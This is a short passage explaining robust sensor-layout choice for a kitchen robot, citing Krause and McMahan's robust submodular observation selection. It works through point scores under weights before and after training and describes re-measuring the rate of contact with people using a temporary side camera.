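One precaution is to choose a layout that does reasonably well under several sets of weights. Krause, McMahan and colleagues (2008) developed an algorithm for such problems in *Robust Submodular Observation Selection*. In the kitchen, the front camera and the force sensor would score 75 points under the original weights and 87.5 under the weights after training. The wrist camera and the force sensor would score 80 and 40. Choosing the front camera therefore gives up 5 points at the start to avoid being 47.5 points worse off after training.

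The developer also has to measure the failure rates again after training, using sensors outside the chosen layout. A temporary side camera could measure the rate of contact with people. Over a thousand attempts, it would record about six contacts if the rate had tripled and two if it had not, so the result might still leave some doubt.
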